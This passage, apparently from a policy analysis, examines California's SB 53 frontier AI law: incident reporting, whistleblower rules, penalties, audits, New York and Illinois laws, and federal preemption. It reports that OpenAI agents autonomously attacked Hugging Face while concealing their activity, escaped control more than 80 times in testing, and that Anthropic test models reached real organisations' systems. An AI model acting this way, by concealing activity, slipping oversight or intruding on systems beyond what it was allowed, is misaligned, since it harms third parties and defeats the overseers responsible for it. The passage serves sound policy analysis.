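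The office has a better argument on the remaining condition, that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the hearing that the attack depended on an unusual combination of circumstances, including a highly persistent internal-only model and reduced safeguards (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He said OpenAI had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face customer data. But he also said the incident showed that AI could now carry out complete cyberattacks autonomously. If hundreds of agents can do this while concealing their activity, the risk of a much more damaging attack has plausibly increased.

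The wording therefore leaves doubt about whether OpenAI had to report. Neither of the office's reported statements addresses the deception category, and Snow testified before late August, when METR and Redwood Research published their findings. Lindsay declined to give "a categorical legal or policy classification" until OpenAI had finished its investigation.

### Whether a different law would have covered it

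Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that the incident rules left "gaping holes". She said loss of control was reportable only if it could foreseeably cause catastrophic harm. The threshold is lower than that, because a loss of control that injures one person is reportable. But her concern about cyberattacks is sound, because an autonomous attack that did $900 million of damage and hurt nobody would be reportable only if it also met the test for deception. She added that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

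The hearing also brought up a limit of the rules, which require reports only for frontier models. Kyla Guru of Anthropic said the company had searched about 141,000 test logs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. An outside contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet. Guru said one of the models involved was not a frontier model. If it also falls outside the statute's definition of one, SB 53 only encouraged Anthropic to report that case and would not have required a report even if someone had died.

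Without a mandatory report, the public relied on what OpenAI chose to disclose and on outside investigators whose access the company controlled. Mission Local reported that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

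Scott Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. By September he was telling Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack through "multiple state pathways". This is plausible because SB 1047 would have required cybersecurity safeguards before training and yearly audits, even if no one got hurt. But its ban on releasing dangerous models would not have stopped an internal test, and nobody can know whether its safeguards would have prevented this test from going wrong.

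In response to the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In November, as California sued the company over the attack, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) recommended that the state ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

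### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee may know of a danger that no report mentions. SB 53 gives special protection to *covered employees*, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for a protected disclosure or use a contract or company policy to prevent one. A disclosure is protected only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

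SB 53 protects a covered employee's disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not expressly protect disclosures to the press, even in an emergency. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, adds that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

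Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for employees to report concerns. The company must send the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the disclosures with its officers and directors, except those a disclosure accuses. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. As LawAI points out, an employee could properly report a sincere but poorly supported concern and have no claim under these rules if the company identified and punished them.

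Once a dispute reaches court, the rules favour the employee. If a company fires a safety researcher two weeks after she warns the Attorney General about a model, she must show that her warning more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons unrelated to the warning. She can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could stop the retaliation while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing it would discourage her colleagues from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

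The financial consequences of retaliation are less clear. LawAI puts the state's maximum penalty at $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a company with over $500 million in revenue. It expects lawsuits to deter companies more, because whistleblowers could win damages. Luskin is less confident, because SB 53 mentions lawyers' fees and injunctions but does not spell out back pay or compensatory damages.

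### Too little protection, or more than necessary

The San Francisco Public Press argued that the law gives a misleading impression of broad protection. The September amendments had removed protections for contractors, whom Newsom's working group wanted to protect, and limited the special rules to employees in safety roles. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group that supported an early draft, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a danger was large enough to qualify. Wiener called protecting reports about legal practices a bold step, but the newspaper found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already protect such reports and cover contractors.

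SB 53 protects covered employees who warn of a catastrophe before it happens, as long as they have reasonable cause, even if they lack proof. The newspaper's comparison with other laws therefore goes too far when it lists reports made before any harm occurs as unprotected. The definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires actual harm, determines who is a covered employee and does not limit what that employee may report.

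The high threshold for danger is a more serious weakness. A researcher who believes a model could kill 30 people has no protection under SB 53 for saying so unless the company has also broken the law's transparency rules. The law is also unclear about which employees it protects. For the whistleblower rules, critical safety incidents include thefts of model weights that damage property but injure no one, even if the model is not a frontier model. LawAI thinks this broad definition could extend protection to most information-security staff, but a court might limit protection to a company's catastrophic-risk team.

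The San Francisco Public Press found from letters to the Legislature that business opponents objected strongly to the whistleblower provisions in early drafts. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, also took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously and feared that broader rules would invite unfair use. The best argument that new protection was unnecessary is that section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protects employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority to address it. LawAI argued in 2025 that another law covering the same reports would probably be redundant unless it added something new.

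SB 53 protects employees in safety roles who report a serious danger even if it breaks no law, which section 1102.5 does not do. It also made section 1102.5 more useful by creating new legal duties. Section 1102.5 now protects an engineer with no safety role who reports to the state that her company hid a critical safety incident or ignored its framework. The least protected are contractors, whom neither law covers, and employees outside safety roles who discover a serious danger but no violation.

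### Talking to an outside evaluator

A dispute at OpenAI also raises the question of whom employees can safely share information with. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied firing them over safety or for speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

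SB 53's wording probably does not protect an employee for telling METR about a danger, whether or not anyone raises the law in that dispute. METR is a private nonprofit, not a government authority or part of the company's management. Section 1102.5 has the same limit. LawAI notes that evaluators also have no protection from retaliation under SB 53. The law requires large developers to explain how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not protect the conversations those assessments depend on.

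An employee who had raised the same danger with a manager or the Attorney General would have a stronger case. If that report contributed to the employee's dismissal, the company would have to prove that it would have fired the employee anyway, perhaps for mishandling confidential information. An employee could also tell the Attorney General that the company was breaking its framework's promise to cooperate with outside evaluators. SB 53 would protect that report, but not a conversation with the evaluator about the same problem.

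## Penalties, outside checks and the dispute over self-regulation

A whistleblower can report a violation of SB 53 to the Attorney General, but only the Attorney General, not a city or a person harmed by the violation, can sue for a penalty. The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, lists four violations by a company: failing to publish or submit a required document, breaking the ban on misleading statements, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with its own safety framework. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity.

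Section 22757.15 sets penalties only for large frontier developers. A startup with $400 million in revenue that trained a frontier model and concealed a critical safety incident would break the same reporting rule that applies to OpenAI, but it would face no penalty under that section. The state might still sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices in general.

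### What a violation costs

Large frontier developers have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of what any of them takes in each year. A company with $10 billion in revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. If a safety test would delay a profitable model by several weeks, skipping the test and paying the penalty could cost less than running it.

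SB 1047 would have tied its penalties to the cost of training, whereas SB 53's maximum is the same however much a company spends. For a first violation, SB 1047's maximum would have been ten times SB 53's on a $100 million training run, and $100 million on a $1 billion run.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047's penalties applied if a model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. But SB 53's penalties apply when a developer fails to produce a required document or breaks a commitment, even if nobody gets hurt. The committee still considered SB 53's enforcement much more lenient.

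Penalties under SB 53 can also add up because the cap applies to each violation, but the clause does not explain how to count violations. If a company skips five tests that its framework requires for one model, a court might find one violation or five. Ten violations would bring the maximum to $10 million, or 2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold.

### Complaints from business

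The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to the penalties in a joint letter to the Legislature. They opposed a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and wanted the state to pursue only material failures. They also argued that a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days, and asked for a "right to cure" that would give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

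Two of these complaints overstate the burden. The penalty depends on severity, so a court does not have to impose the maximum for a minor omission. A developer can also amend an incident report as it learns more, so it need not finish investigating within 15 days. The complaint about paperwork is stronger, because the clause penalises failure to publish a "compliant" document and has no exception for trivial defects.

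A right to cure would suit those defects. If a framework omitted one of the ten required topics, the company could add it within 60 days and the public would lose little. But it would not suit a skipped safety test, because people could use the untested model for two months before the company ran the test.

Companies also objected to facing different rules in each state. Even Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told the committee that it would prefer federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations", but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. SB 53 partly addresses this concern by overriding local rules on frontier models and allowing the Office of Emergency Services to recognise federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's.

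Neither OpenAI nor Meta appears on the committee's September 2025 lists of supporters and opponents. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, two business associations, opposed the bill outright. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, and in September it urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

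### Who checks that companies comply

In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that SB 53 "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". ARI expected the state to catch only fairly egregious violations, because it would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The yearly audits that legislators removed in September 2025 would have been a systematic check.

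It can be hard for outsiders to tell which companies the law covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Anthropic was not on the list, although it had published a framework under SB 53 five months earlier. An Attorney General who relied on public estimates could overlook a company that had not published a framework.

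ARI's other main criticism was that SB 53 sets no minimum standard. In its view, a company could write in effect that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. That is slightly overstated, given the statute's definition of a framework, but a company could comply with very weak protocols. ARI also pointed out that if a company discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use, SB 53 requires it to reduce the risk only if its framework promised action.

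Audits would not solve this second problem. In the earlier example of two companies that skip the same test, an auditor could establish that Alder broke its promise to run it, but would have to pass Birch, which promised only to consider testing. To make both companies run the test, the state would need a minimum standard as well as auditors.

Newsom told an interviewer that the law "does a little, not enough", according to ARI. In September 2026 he signed two further laws on auditing. Xinhua reported that one of them, SB 813, sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. The other, AB 1405, requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

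These laws could help an auditing industry develop, but SB 53 still does not require developers to hire an auditor. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate California system while national and international standards were still developing.

### Enforcement in the first year

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. The group cannot ask a court to impose the law's penalty, because only the Attorney General can bring such a case.

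In December Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was monitoring compliance with SB 53, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). But when he sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, he used older laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public bodies to act against public nuisances. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim of unlawful business practice, but the caption does not cite SB 53 or indicate that the state is seeking its penalties.

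The older laws have advantages for the state. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money, but the state also wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop or correct dangerous practices. A claim under SB 53 that OpenAI failed to report the attack would also be harder to win because the Office of Emergency Services had already testified that the attack did not meet the threshold for a report.

Some of the allegations nevertheless resemble violations of SB 53. California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. To prove a violation of SB 53, the state would also have to show either that the policies were part of the safety framework the law requires or that the statements about safeguards concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with that framework.

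The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Because SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly, OpenAI may not have had to report many of them. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If these allegations are accurate, even an official with subpoena power struggled to learn what had happened, and outsiders who depend on a company's published reports would know much less.

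### New York follows California, and Illinois goes further

Critics of self-regulation fear that writing companies' own practices into law makes stricter rules less likely, because companies can argue that the problem is already solved. Supporters expect it to make stricter rules more likely. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules. In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Ziosi and twelve co-authors describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies. They write that the law "should not be" the final chapter, and that California needs stronger outside evaluation and a response to AI that automates AI research.

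Three contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the report's advisory group, is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The report discloses these moves and notes that all three did their work on it before moving. Anthropic and OpenAI benefit from letting companies design their own safety practices, so readers may want to somewhat discount the report's support for that approach. Its call for stronger outside evaluation is harder to attribute to the companies' interests, although OpenAI now supports audits too.

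New York's experience gives the critics some support. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required reasonable safeguards and prohibited the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a milder version that December, three months after Newsom signed SB 53.

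According to CSIS, the final version of New York's law adopted California's computing and revenue thresholds and dropped protection for whistleblowers. It also dropped a fiercely opposed requirement for outside evaluation. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million, the same as in California. New York kept one stricter rule. When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

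The timing suggests that SB 53 gave New York a weaker model to copy, but it does not prove that SB 53 caused the changes. CSIS says frontier AI laws are similar because the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups take part in the debates over all of them. Those companies might have won much the same concessions in New York without SB 53.

Illinois, however, shows that a state can add independent audits to SB 53's approach without returning to SB 1047. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, also relies on safety frameworks and incident reports, but it includes the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it that month as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California might also benefit if Illinois's auditors examine the same companies and share what they find.

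### California's proposals for 2027

Bonta and Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, announced a much stricter Californian bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new legislative session. Two of its sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project, had also sponsored SB 53. Focal News reported that the bill would apply to the five AI companies "moving fastest", which Becker did not name.

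The bill would limit the share of a company's computing power that could go to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. If the limit were 20%, for example, a company with 100,000 AI chips could use no more than 20,000 for this work at a time. A company would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review the computing limit and the waiting period every quarter.

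Each company would report monthly on how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Verification would matter a great deal because an experiment can serve both purposes, and a company would have reason to classify it as safety work. Becker said the cost of the evaluations was still undecided.

Under SB 53, a company decides how much risk is acceptable, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own rules. Becker's bill would have the state set some of the limits itself.

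Other proposals that day would also go beyond SB 53. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. The Assure Act would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). SB 1047 included both audits and shutdown provisions. CSIS, whose analysis ran to June 2026, had found that the newer state bills it examined all left out the shutdown requirement.

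SB 53 did not end the debate in California, since two of its sponsors returned with a stricter bill little more than a year later. The law may not have produced the evidence for stricter rules that its supporters had expected. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack from the companies involved, and the state maintained that SB 53 did not require a report. The new bills may fail, or be narrowed as SB 53 was in September 2025. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign them.

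### Whether SB 53 should be the federal standard

Congress could stop California from building on SB 53. In 2025 it considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national framework that would override existing and future state AI laws.

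CSIS argues that Congress should learn from the states' experiments, and reports that the core elements of laws such as SB 53 are already inspiring a possible federal bill. National rules would cover developers wherever they were based, and would also spare companies from meeting several deadlines for reporting the same incident.

ARI considers SB 53 a good first step for a state but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. One reason is that California's Legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct an outdated definition fairly quickly, while Congress can take years to update a law even when most members agree. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency change which companies and incidents the law covers, set minimum safety standards and respond to emergencies. SB 53 gives no California agency those powers.

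If Congress adopted SB 53's rules as a national minimum that states could exceed, Illinois could keep its audits and California could still pass Becker's limits on computing power. Adopting the same rules but barring states from exceeding them would block both measures, and companies across the country would set their own safety standards until Congress acted again.
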